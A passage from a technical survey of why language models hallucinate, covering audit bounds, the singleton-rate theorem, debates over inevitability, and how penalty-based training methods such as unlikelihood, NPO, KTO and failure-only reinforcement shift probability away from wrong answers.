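For a language model, the formula gives a much less practical number. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters belongs to a class of 2^(16 billion) members, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. With M = 10, ε₁ = 1 and ε₂ = 1%, the bound is about 10¹⁴ checks, ignoring constants. Because this is an upper bound, actual training may need far fewer checks, but developers can't use it to plan a labelling budget.

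Step 2 is also hard to carry out. The theorem counts it as a single operation, but finding the best-fitting network that excludes a list of items is a hard optimisation problem. The theorem also requires generators that can give an item a probability of exactly zero. Language models normally give every string a positive probability unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens. Without such a cut-off, no model passes step 2 once the list contains an item, and q* does not exist if any string is invalid.

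A second theorem suits such models better, because it allows q* an error rate of up to α and requires the output's error rate to be at most α + ε₂. Its algorithm can also output a dummy symbol where an item might be invalid, much like answering "I don't know". The bound on the number of checks rises to the order of M³ log²|Q| / (ε₁³ε₂³), times a logarithmic factor. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists for this version, even with a solver for the optimisation problem.

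### What a clean audit certifies

Auditing a finished generator requires no search through Q, so the number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the model. Hanneke and colleagues note that about (1/ε₂) log(1/δ) checks suffice to test a generator's error rate with failure probability δ. If a generator errs on a fraction ε of its outputs, n independent random checks find no errors with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives the exact number of error-free checks needed to rule out an error rate of ε or more with 95% confidence.

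| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A model has to be much better than the threshold to pass reliably. One with a true error rate of 0.5% gets through 299 checks without an error only 22% of the time. An auditor who wants to allow for one error can plan 473 checks in advance and pass the model if it makes at most one error. An auditor who instead keeps adding checks after finding an error, until the model passes, does not get the same confidence.

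Like a PAC guarantee, the certificate covers only the mix of prompts that the auditor sampled. Suppose one prompt in a thousand asks about drug doses and the model gets all of these wrong. An audit of 299 random prompts has a 74% chance of including no such question. If a tenth of a hospital's prompts concern doses, the model's error rate there is at least 10%, even though the certificate was correct for the original mix.

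The certificate also covers only one version of the model. If a developer audits twenty successive versions, each with an error rate of exactly 1%, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. To keep that chance at 5%, each version needs about 600 clean checks. Each audit needs fresh outputs, because a model trained to correct the errors found in one audit will do better on those questions than on others.

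The arithmetic counts only errors that the checker recognises. If the checker misses half of all errors at random, 299 clean checks rule out a true error rate of 2% or more, instead of 1% or more. If it accepts a particular false belief every time, repeating the check will never reveal that error. Neither problem arises with the invalidity oracle, because by definition it recognises every error.

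### Learning without a checker

The checks are necessary because a learner cannot always work out what to avoid from valid examples alone. *No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) proves that a proper learner given only valid examples can fail even when it has just two models to choose from and one of them makes almost no errors.

In their construction, statements are points on a line from 0 to 1. Model A generates points evenly from the left half and model B from the right half. In one possible world, the whole left half is true, along with a finite set of points scattered at random over the right half. Half of the training data come from the left half and the rest from the scattered points. The other possible world is the mirror image. If there are enough scattered points, a sample of n examples probably contains no repeats, so it looks the same in both worlds. Any rule for choosing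 between A and B therefore picks the wrong model with probability above a third in some world. The wrong model's output is then false every time, because the model has zero probability of generating one of the finitely many true points in its half.

The number of scattered points depends on n, so enough data would produce repeats in any fixed world, but no sample size is enough for every world. A learner with a checker could find out which world it is in with a single check of a point generated from model A.

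An improper learner can avoid errors by repeating its training examples, but then it produces nothing new. To do better, Wu and colleagues assume that the set of facts belongs to a known collection of possible sets with a finite VC dimension. This dimension is the largest number of statements for which the collection allows every combination of true and false. Their learner keeps all the sets that contain every training example. It then chooses the most informative generator, for example the one with the highest entropy, from those that put less than ε of their output outside each of these sets. If the VC dimension is d, about (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to keep the error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ. The output is also at least as informative as the source of the data. The method is not computationally efficient.

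Wu and colleagues write that the need for assumptions about the facts fits with post-training on human feedback. This is weak support for feedback, because their positive theorem uses no feedback. They describe the method as "unsupervised without any need of human labeling". The theorem assumes that the learner knows in advance which sets of facts are possible, and it does not show that human judgements could supply that knowledge.

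A finite VC dimension may also be very large. In Wu and colleagues' lower-bound example, the source nearly always produces one common statement and occasionally produces one of d rare true statements, which look just like d false ones. Any learner needs on the order of d/ε examples to say something new as often as the source does, where ε is the error rate. Until it has seen enough of the rare statements, at least half of the unseen ones are false. (Wu and colleagues mistakenly put this share at three quarters or more, but correcting it changes only the constant in the bound.) If d is one million and ε is 1%, d/ε is 100 million.

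A proper learner can generate mostly false statements even when the VC dimension is small. Wu and colleagues give an example with two sets of 100 statements that have one statement in common. One of the sets is the truth, but the data contain only the shared statement. The learner has to choose one set and generate evenly from it, and if it chooses the wrong one, 99% of its output is false.

### Negative examples from the model's own output

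A learner can sometimes produce its own negative examples. Kalavasis and colleagues study a problem they call *PAC learning to sample*. The real examples are drawn uniformly at random from an unknown set of valid bit strings, and the learner must generate strings nearly uniformly from that set. This requirement rules out both frequent errors and mere repetition of the data. With unlimited computing time, the learner needs on the order of d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is again the VC dimension.

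With limited computing time, the learner first finds any rule that accepts all the real examples. This rule accepts nearly all valid strings, but it may also accept vastly more invalid ones. The learner then samples strings at random from those the rule accepts and labels them all invalid. It needs no checker for this, because valid strings are such a small fraction of the accepted set that it is unlikely to sample one. Next, it finds a second rule that accepts the real examples and rejects the sampled strings, and it keeps only the strings that both rules accept. With high probability, this at least halves the accepted set. The learner repeats the procedure with the smaller set, adding one rule per round.

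For strings of 100 bits, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate rules and a failure probability of 5%, the formulas of Kalavasis and colleagues give about 1,400 artificial negatives per round and at most 100 rounds. Learning methods that still work when most of the negative examples are missing need fewer rounds. If one negative in a thousand is enough, each round can shrink the set by a factor of about 500, so roughly a dozen rounds are enough. The number of rounds matters because generating strings that satisfy many rules at once can be much harder than generating strings that satisfy one. In the digital-signature example of Kalavasis and colleagues, sampling from two rules together can amount to forging signatures.

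The shrinking has to stop while the set is still much too large, because the learner would otherwise start labelling valid strings invalid. In the example above, the guarantee allows the remaining set to be up to about 180 million times the size of the valid one. A language model that already answers 90% of questions correctly is far past the point where shrinking must stop, because if a developer labelled all its answers false, nine labels in ten would be wrong.

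Kalavasis and colleagues close the remaining gap by subtraction. Their learner estimates averages over the whole remaining set by generating from it, and averages over the valid strings from the real examples. Once it finds the share of valid strings by trying a range of values, it can calculate the averages over the invalid strings without any labels. This works only because the real examples represent all valid strings evenly. Ordinary text repeats some facts thousands of times and omits others, so a true statement that never appears in it can look just like a false one.

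## Facts that follow no pattern

For some facts, nothing in a body of text helps a learner tell an unseen true statement from a false one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) calls these facts arbitrary and gives the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A model that has learned how people write can predict that "sandwich" or "salad" is likely after "tuna", but if it makes up whole sentences of this kind, nearly all of them will be false. The paper contrasts arbitrary facts with systematic ones such as 572 < 120,523, which a learner can work out from other examples.

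Any model that gives every string a positive probability will eventually state a falsehood, but this would hardly matter if it happened once in a billion answers, so Kalai and Vempala study how often it happens. They show that a base model that fits its training text well must produce false arbitrary facts at a rate close to the singleton rate, or higher. Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that receive prompts and may answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on Kalai and Vempala's framework, also takes the rate of falsehoods as its central quantity.

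### Turning a generator into a classifier

The 2025 proof compares generation with a classification problem called *Is-It-Valid*. Each prompt c has a set V_c of valid answers and a set E_c of plausible but wrong ones. If the prompt asks for a birthday, V_c contains the right date and "I don't know", and E_c contains the other 364 dates. The task is to distinguish prompts with valid answers, distributed as in the training text, from prompts with an answer picked at random from E_c. Each kind makes up half of the examples.

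Any base model can serve as a classifier for this task. It accepts an answer if it gives that answer a probability above 1/K, where K is the size of the smallest set E_c, and rejects it otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of examples that this classifier gets wrong, and err the share of wrong answers when the model generates. Then, for error-free training text and any base model,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \delta.$$

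The last term, δ, is a calibration gap, the difference between how often the model's own answers exceed the threshold and how often the answers in the training text do.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, published in *Nature*, gives a short proof that treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Applied to birthdays, the proof goes as follows.

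Suppose first that the classifier accepts a wrong date. The model must then generate that date with probability above 1/364. In the classification task, the same date makes up only 1/728 of the examples for its prompt, because half of those examples are wrong answers, split evenly among 364 dates. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The classifier can also reject valid answers. Suppose a fraction b of the training text consists of answers to which the model gives a probability of 1/364 or less. The classifier rejects these answers, which adds b/2 to err_iiv. The model must also produce such low-probability answers at least b − δ of the time. At most two of them per prompt are valid, and the model produces each with probability at most 1/364, so these valid answers make up at most 2/364 of its output. The other low-probability answers are errors,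 and they make up at least b − δ − 2/364 of its output. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

For birthdays, the middle term lowers the bound by only about half a percentage point. For true/false questions, which have one valid and one wrong answer, the term is 1 and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

### Why the calibration gap tends to be small

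If δ is large, a simple adjustment to the model's probabilities would lower the pretraining loss. Suppose 60% of a model's answers lie above the threshold, but only 50% of those in the text do. Suppose also that we multiply the probabilities of all answers above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale so that the total is one. At s = 1, the slope of the pretraining loss with respect to s is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, so a slightly smaller s lowers the loss. δ should therefore be near zero for a network that can approximate this adjustment and has been trained to a local minimum of the loss.

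A small gap is a weak requirement, since even a model that gives every string the same probability meets it exactly. It is also easy to check by comparing a sample of training text with a sample of the model's output.

The empirical evidence is more limited than the argument. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. Kalai and Vempala point out that this differs from the calibration that matters for generated facts. A model can state the same fact in many wordings, so they define calibration over facts instead of words. The 2025 theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that each fact can be written in only one way, as with a date in a fixed format.

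### The bound for arbitrary facts

The remaining question is how large err_iiv must be. In the arbitrary-facts model, each prompt has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random and independently of the other prompts' answers. The training text gives this answer with a probability that may vary by prompt, and otherwise gives "I don't know".

The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats a birthday that never appears in the training text as if it were chosen at random after training, since the date can't have influenced the model. Suppose the classifier accepts 100 of the 365 dates. It then rejects the right date with probability 265/365 and accepts a random wrong date with probability 100/365. The average of these two error rates is one half, however many dates the classifier accepts. So 2·err_iiv is at least about as large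 as the *missing mass*, the probability that a new example from the same source answers a question the training text left unanswered.

Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but the singleton rate estimates it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a fact has probability q of being the next example. The chance that N examples omit it and the next one supplies it is q(1 − q)^N. Its expected contribution to the singleton rate is q(1 − q)^(N−1), which is almost the same. Summing each expression over all facts gives the expected missing mass and the expected singleton rate, which are therefore nearly equal.

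Writing sr for the singleton rate, Kalai and colleagues prove that every training algorithm satisfies, with probability at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta.$$

The third term allows for chance variation in the training sample. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.2, the bound depends on the number of examples as follows.

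| Training examples N | Allowance for chance | Lower bound on err |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ |
| 10⁸ | 0.015 | 0.180 − δ |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.002 | 0.193 − δ |

Below about 330,000 examples, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The original theorem would be uninformative about birthdays at any N. In its simplest form, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible false ones. For dates, the amount subtracted is 300/364, or about 0.82.

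The new bound is nearly tight. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated model that has memorized every date in its training data. For people whose dates are not in that data, the model gives a date as often as the text does, but picks it at random. With 10⁸ examples and a singleton rate of 0.2, its error rate is at most about 0.201.

That model makes errors only about people whose birthdays it has never seen, not about people whose birthdays appear once. The singletons only indicate how common unseen people are. Kalai and colleagues' summary, that a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear exactly once, is therefore easy to misread. The singleton rate is also a share of all examples, not of distinct facts. If 20 people have one mention each and four celebrities share 80 mentions, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 24 people are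 singletons. Like a PAC guarantee, the error rate applies only to the mix of questions in the source, so users who mostly ask about obscure people will see more errors.

Writers who state a date normally know it, and they state it whether or not a base model could have learned it. A calibrated model answers as often as writers do but lacks their knowledge, so it has to guess, even if its training text includes writers admitting ignorance.

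### Tests, and errors the bound does not cover

According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Miao and Kearns ran simulations in which they varied how much of the training set was novel, and found that this drove hallucination as Kalai and Vempala had predicted. Kalai and colleagues write in *Nature* that the follow-up work "largely corroborates" the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. Simulations are good evidence for the mechanism, because the experimenter can set the singleton rate and hold other things fixed. They are weaker evidence about the size of the effect in a model trained on the web, where researchers would have to decide what counts as a single fact before they could count its mentions.

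The bound does not explain two familiar kinds of error. The first is invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Authors list their publications on web pages, CVs and indexes, so few references should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. The second is miscounted letters. Counting letters has a clear rule, but DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled out the word and counted one D. More examples of letter counts might not help a model that reads text in multi-letter tokens.

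Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described a scientist to models in terms that fitted two candidates, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which scientist was meant. The researchers also asked about the relevant facts separately to check whether the models knew them. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models had only the two names to choose from. Many errors remained even when the model had answered the separate questions correctly, which shows that knowing a fact is not enough to prevent an error about it. Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to frequent associations that override the deciding fact. Because they chose the questions to provoke this failure, the error rates don't indicate how common it is in ordinary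 use.

### What a label can teach

The proof also supports the earlier point that feedback on one person's birthday gives no information about anyone else's. In one step, Kalai and colleagues choose a birthday after training. They apply this step to pretraining text, but it seems to work equally well for labels, as long as no rater has provided information about that birthday. This inference relies on the arbitrary-facts model and fails wherever facts are related. For example, a label on one twin's birthday gives a lot of information about the other's.

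The number of labels needed to teach facts that follow no pattern grows in proportion to the number of facts. Suppose a model always answers, and its training text omits a million people who are equally likely to be asked about. If raters supply correct answers for 10,000 of these people, the model's error rate on the whole million falls from nearly 100% to about 99%. Reducing it to 1% would require correct answers for about 990,000.

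Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim that even more examples are needed. For m independent yes/no facts, a permitted error rate ε and a failure probability δ (here not the calibration gap), they put the number on the order of (m/ε²) log(m/δ). In their proof, they use a formula for how many examples are enough as if it gave the number required. The factor 1/ε² can't be right if the labels are correct and all the facts are equally common, because a learner that memorises will then have seen every fact after about m ln(m/δ) random examples, however small ε is. This objection doesn't affect the linear growth in m, since a learner can do no better than guess on facts it has not seen.

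Teaching a model to abstain may take far fewer labels, because "say that you don't know when the name is unfamiliar" is a single rule that applies to every name. If the model has some internal signal of unfamiliarity, a modest number of labels might teach it to use that signal for people no rater has asked about. This is also a conjecture. The arbitrary-facts theorem is consistent with it, because "I don't know" is a valid answer to every prompt, but the theorem doesn't show that such a signal exists.

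An experiment in the *Nature* version gives some support. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA test twice, then judge whether its two answers to each question agreed. They counted a disagreement as an abstention. The published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. For Claude Opus 4.5, wrong answers fell from about 30% to 20% and correct ones from 37% to 34%. The procedure used no labels on individual facts, so the models must have carried some general sign of their own ignorance. But Kalai and colleagues imposed the abstentions, so the experiment does not test whether a model trained to abstain on some questions will also abstain on others. Whether training rewards abstention at all depends on how developers grade the answers.

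### Systems that avoid the bound

The bound applies to calibrated models, and a developer can give up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a system made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It answers what it can look up or compute and otherwise outputs "I don't know", so it never makes an error.

The theorem still holds for this system, because its lower bound on errors shrinks as the gap δ grows. In the birthday example, suppose that 20% of the text consists of dates for people missing from the database. The system gives those dates a probability of zero, so only 80% of the text lies above the threshold. All of the system's own output lies above it, because the system produces only stored dates and confident abstentions. The gap δ is therefore 0.2, which puts the lower bound below zero. A low error rate on arbitrary facts requires a gap of this kind, and post-training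 can create one. Kalai and Vempala therefore interpret their theorem as a reason why base models may need post-training, not as a proof that hallucination is unavoidable.

Another remedy is retrieval, in which a system searches a database or the web and adds what it finds to the prompt. A birthday is arbitrary given only a name, but not once the prompt includes a page that states the date. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must contradict a document in its prompt, since a developer could compare the output with the document and filter out mismatches. They note that OpenAI reported a larger reduction for GPT-4 in such contradictions than in errors about the outside world. They also argue that a database can help even if it contains nothing beyond the training text, because a model may fail to reproduce facts that appear many times in that text.

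Retrieval can supply a missing fact only if someone has recorded it where the system can find it. If a birthday is unlisted, the search finds nothing, and the model must still guess or abstain. Kalai and colleagues add that retrieval may not help with letter-counting errors, where no fact is missing.

### Is hallucination inevitable for every system?

Other writers claim that no system can avoid hallucination, whether or not it is calibrated. In the best-known proof, from 2024, Ziwei Xu and colleagues construct a world in which every language model errs. Mohsin and colleagues present a version that uses Georg Cantor's method of diagonalisation. They number all possible models and questions, then define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least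 once.

The proof chooses the true answers based on the list of models, and it gives no reason to think that real facts follow such a construction. One error per model is also compatible with an error rate of practically zero. Mohsin and colleagues claim in a second theorem that each model errs infinitely often, but their construction doesn't establish this. They choose which model to contradict on question k by taking the remainder of k divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the construction again contradicts each model on only one question. A schedule that returns to every model infinitely often, such as 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, and so on, would repair the proof.

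The third argument uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for all programs. A model that must always answer yes or no is therefore wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of the correct answers for those programs would produce the algorithm Turing proved impossible. The argument doesn't apply to a system that can decline to answer. For example, a system that runs the program for an hour, reports "it stops" if the program stops in that time, and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never makes an error.

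Bowen Xu, who did not co-write the 2024 proof, raises similar objections to it in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025). The proof needs infinitely many inputs, but real models have length limits. It also counts "I don't know" as an error because it allows only one correct answer per question. Xu also reports a reply by Suzuki and colleagues, who prove that enough good data and suitable algorithms can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. This result is compatible with the singleton bound, because the singleton rate goes to zero as the data grow if the set of facts is finite and its source stays the same. However, Kalai and Vempala warn that in many natural collections a constant share of items appears only once, no matter how large the sample becomes.

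Xu's own argument for inevitability does not assume that future questions resemble past data. In what he calls an open world, tasks and circumstances are unbounded, and no finite experience guarantees that a generalisation will hold. He distinguishes errors about facts in the training data, which a developer can in principle correct, from false generalisations, which he considers inevitable. The open-world premise rules out a guarantee of correctness but does not imply any particular error rate, so a system may still be right nearly all the time.

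Kalai and colleagues reply to claims that errors are inevitable by noting that models can abstain when uncertain, though they agree that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. Xu argues that abstaining on everything outside the record is no solution, because a system that knows 1 + 1 = 2 and x · 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 · 2. Both sides accept that a sufficiently narrow system can avoid errors, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. They differ over how much breadth a system may give up and still count as a solution. Xu extends his argument to error detectors, which also have to judge statements unlike any in their training data.

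## Training methods that penalise wrong answers

A training algorithm has to turn the label "false" into a change in the model's probabilities, and the theorem of Karbasi and colleagues on negative examples doesn't cover that step. The algorithms in use all lower the probability of an answer labelled false, but they differ in how strongly they lower it and when they stop. When the algorithm only applies a penalty, the model's existing probabilities determine which other answers become more likely.

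### Where the probability goes

Suppose a model chooses among separate answers to one question. It gives each answer j a score z_j, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The simplest penalty on a wrong answer y moves the scores in the direction that lowers log p_y fastest. The derivative of log p_y is 1 − p_y with respect to y's own score and −p_j with respect to any other score. One step of size η therefore gives

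$$z_y \to z_y - \eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad z_j \to z_j + \eta\, p_j \quad (j \neq y).$$

Penalising a wrong answer raises the score of each other answer in proportion to that other answer's current probability. The increase does not depend on whether the answer is true, so the score of a likely false answer rises more than that of an unlikely true one.

This example uses DeepSeek-V3's three wrong guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday, with invented probabilities and η = 1. In the last column, the penalised answer is a different wrong answer with a probability close to zero.

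| Answer | Before | After penalising 3 July | After penalising a near-zero answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July (false) | 40% | 22.5% | 44.1% |
| 15 June (false) | 30% | 41.5% | 29.9% |
| 1 January (false) | 20% | 25.0% | 18.1% |
| "I don't know" | 8% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| The right date | 2% | 2.1% | 1.5% |

The penalty lowers the probability of 3 July as intended, but 15 June gains about two thirds of the lost probability, so the share of wrong answers only falls from 90% to 89%. Removing 3 July and scaling up the probabilities of the other answers by the same factor would have reduced it to 83%.

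Penalising the answer with near-zero probability raises the share of wrong answers to 92%, because the step can take almost no probability from that answer but still raises the leading answer's score most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this kind of concentration of probability the "squeezing effect". *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, traces it to "easy negatives", meaning bad answers that the model already avoids. Developers therefore have good reason to penalise wrong answers the model actually gives instead of invented, obviously wrong ones.

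The same step helps much more when the right answer is already among the most likely. If a model gives a wrong date 50% probability, the right date 40% and another wrong date 10%, penalising the first once raises the right date to 59%.

### What a "wrong" label can teach

This fits the amount of information in a "wrong" label, which is tiny when all 365 dates are equally likely. A hundred such labels on different dates provide less than half a bit in total. Finding the date by elimination takes 183 guesses on average, counting the successful one. But when only two equally likely dates remain, a "wrong" label provides a full bit and identifies the correct date.

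Negative feedback can also help a model that has no information about a person's birthday, provided that it can answer "I don't know" without penalty. Penalising wrong dates for thousands of people could then teach the model a general tendency to abstain, even though it would learn hardly any birthdays.

### How hard to push, and when to stop

If a loss depends on the wrong answer only through its probability p_y, it moves separate scores in the same direction as the simple penalty does. The choice of loss changes only the step size, which becomes ηm for some multiplier m. A better multiplier can prevent damage, but it can't steer probability towards the right date.

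*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the loss −log(1 − p_y) to stop models from repeating themselves, not from stating falsehoods. When the model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The method penalises tokens that have already occurred in the passage and simultaneously rewards the token that actually comes next. The reward directs the probability taken from the penalised tokens towards the actual next token, whereas a "false" label alone doesn't specify where that probability should go.

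Negative preference optimisation (NPO) comes from research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget chosen training data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, took the loss of DPO, a method that trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and dropped the preferred answer. What remains is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p_y}{q_y}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

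where q_y is the answer's probability under the starting model and β is a setting that the developer chooses.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single answers labelled "desirable" or "undesirable". Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, modelled it on prospect theory, which describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In KTO, the gain is log(p_y/q_y), and the reference point K is an estimate of how far the whole model has drifted from its starting point. The loss for an undesirable answer is λ(1 − s), where s = σ(β(K − log(p_y/q_y))), λ is a weight and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

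In reinforcement learning from failures alone, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and the algorithm trains only on the wrong ones. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) analyse a loss on p_y itself, for which m = p_y. But they trained with a loss that divides p_y by its value when the answer was sampled, so m starts at 1.

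| Penalty | Multiplier m | When it fades |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed training loss | 1 | Never |
| Unlikelihood | p_y/(1 − p_y) | When the answer becomes unlikely |
| NPO | 2p_y^β/(p_y^β + q_y^β) | When p_y falls far below q_y |
| KTO, undesirable answer | λβs(1 − s) | When log(p_y/q_y) is far from K in either direction |
| Failure-only reinforcement | p_y divided by its value at sampling | Zero after a 20% fall, until the model samples again |

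Only unlikelihood reliably avoids pushing down answers whose probability is already near zero, because its multiplier depends on the probability itself and not on how far it has changed. With other methods, the penalty can also fade only after a very large drop in probability. With β = 0.1, NPO keeps more than a tenth of its initial strength until the answer's probability has fallen by a factor of about six trillion. For a 30-token answer, this requires each token's probability to fall only to about 37% of its starting value.

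Language models apply the softmax to one token at a time, and the formula holds at each token. Zhu and colleagues point out that this protects ordinary language. In a wrong answer that begins "He was born on", those words have probabilities close to one, so 1 − p_y is close to zero and the penalty has little effect on them. It mainly affects the tokens the model was unsure about.

### Penalties on memorised facts

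Zhang and colleagues tested factual recall by training a model to forget facts. They used TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each, and a version of Llama-2-7B-chat that had learned all of them. The goal was to make the model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors and end up close to a model that had never read about them. The training therefore penalised answers that the model had learned as correct.

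Reversing the training loss quickly reduced the model's general ability to zero, and it produced gibberish. NPO was far more stable. Combined with ordinary training on the authors the model was meant to remember, NPO was the only method that made the model meaningfully forget 10% of the authors while largely preserving its other abilities.

When asked about an author it had been trained to forget, this model gave fluent answers in the usual format with the wrong details. This counts as success for unlearning, because a model never trained on that author would do the same. But it is a warning sign for factual reliability, because the penalty removed one answer and the model gave another plausible one instead of abstaining. Methods that trained the model to say "I don't know" about the forgotten authors had the opposite problem, because the model began to say it in response to commonsense questions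 too.

KTO's results are less direct evidence about facts. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a standard set of comparisons, labelling the preferred answers desirable and the others undesirable, so a false answer counted as desirable whenever it beat a worse one. The model's score rose from 39.0% to 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 57.2% to 58.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test mostly of knowledge questions. *MR-Align* (2025), however, uses KTO's loss to train reasoning models for factual accuracy.

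KTO also needs desirable answers to learn from. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable answers, and KTO still outperformed DPO. But they gave each remaining desirable answer 13.33 times the weight of an undesirable one, so the desirable answers together outweighed the undesirable ones by a third.

### Learning from failures alone

Zhu and colleagues compared training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong attempts only, on correct attempts only, and on both with a standard algorithm called PPO. They used 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight attempts per problem. They then tested the models on other problems and measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

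| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

Training on failures alone nearly matched PPO on single attempts at MATH and kept the base model's variety. (AIME, a competition for school students, has only 30 problems a year, so the gap between 46.7 and 53.3 is two problems.)

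This result concerns reasoning, and the conditions were favourable. The base model already solved 97% of the MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts, so there was nearly always a correct answer that could gain probability when wrong ones were penalised. Qwen3-4B, the other model in the study, can answer with or without a long "thinking" stage. Penalising wrong answers in the mode without thinking raised its single-attempt score to 94.0, close to the 94.5 it had already achieved with thinking. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method refines existing knowledge. The gains also carried over to new problems, as one would expect if the same faulty steps recur across problems, whereas a wrong birthday for one person has no such connection to the next person's.

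Training on failures alone is enough because the probabilities of all correct and all incorrect answers to a question add up to one, so making incorrect answers less likely overall makes correct ones more likely. If the algorithm could average over every possible answer, training on successes and training on failures would update the model identically. The differences in the table must therefore come from limited sampling and implementation details. For example, if all eight attempts are correct but take different routes, training on successes still promotes those routes at the expense of correct ones that the model happened not to sample, and this effect can compound, whereas training on failures changes nothing. This probably explains much of the difference in variety.

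Sampling the model's own answers also partly corrects the problem in the birthday example, because the model will soon give 15 June and be penalised for it. When only one answer is right, each step raises its score by η·p_right·(1 − p_right) and lowers the score of each wrong answer j by η·p_j·p_right, averaged over the model's answers. The right answer therefore gains on all the others, but slowly if it starts out rare. If each answer has its own score, a correct date that starts at 0.1% needs roughly ten times as many steps as one that starts at 1%.

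Training with penalties alone may not stay stable for long. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline noticeably after hundreds of steps. Adding the correct attempts back at a tenth of the weight avoided the decline and raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 76.6%.

Later work examines which wrong answers are most useful for training. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses give a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers, and it trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. It also cites a 2026 finding by Tian and colleagues that training directly on faulty reasoning can improve performance on unfamiliar kinds of task. Like the earlier studies, these are about reasoning rather than recall.

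### When the preferred answer loses too

DPO widens the gap between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a rejected answer. If each answer had its own separate score, a training step would raise the preferred answer's score by η, lower the rejected answer's by η and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred answer would always become more likely. In real networks, both probabilities often fall. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*.

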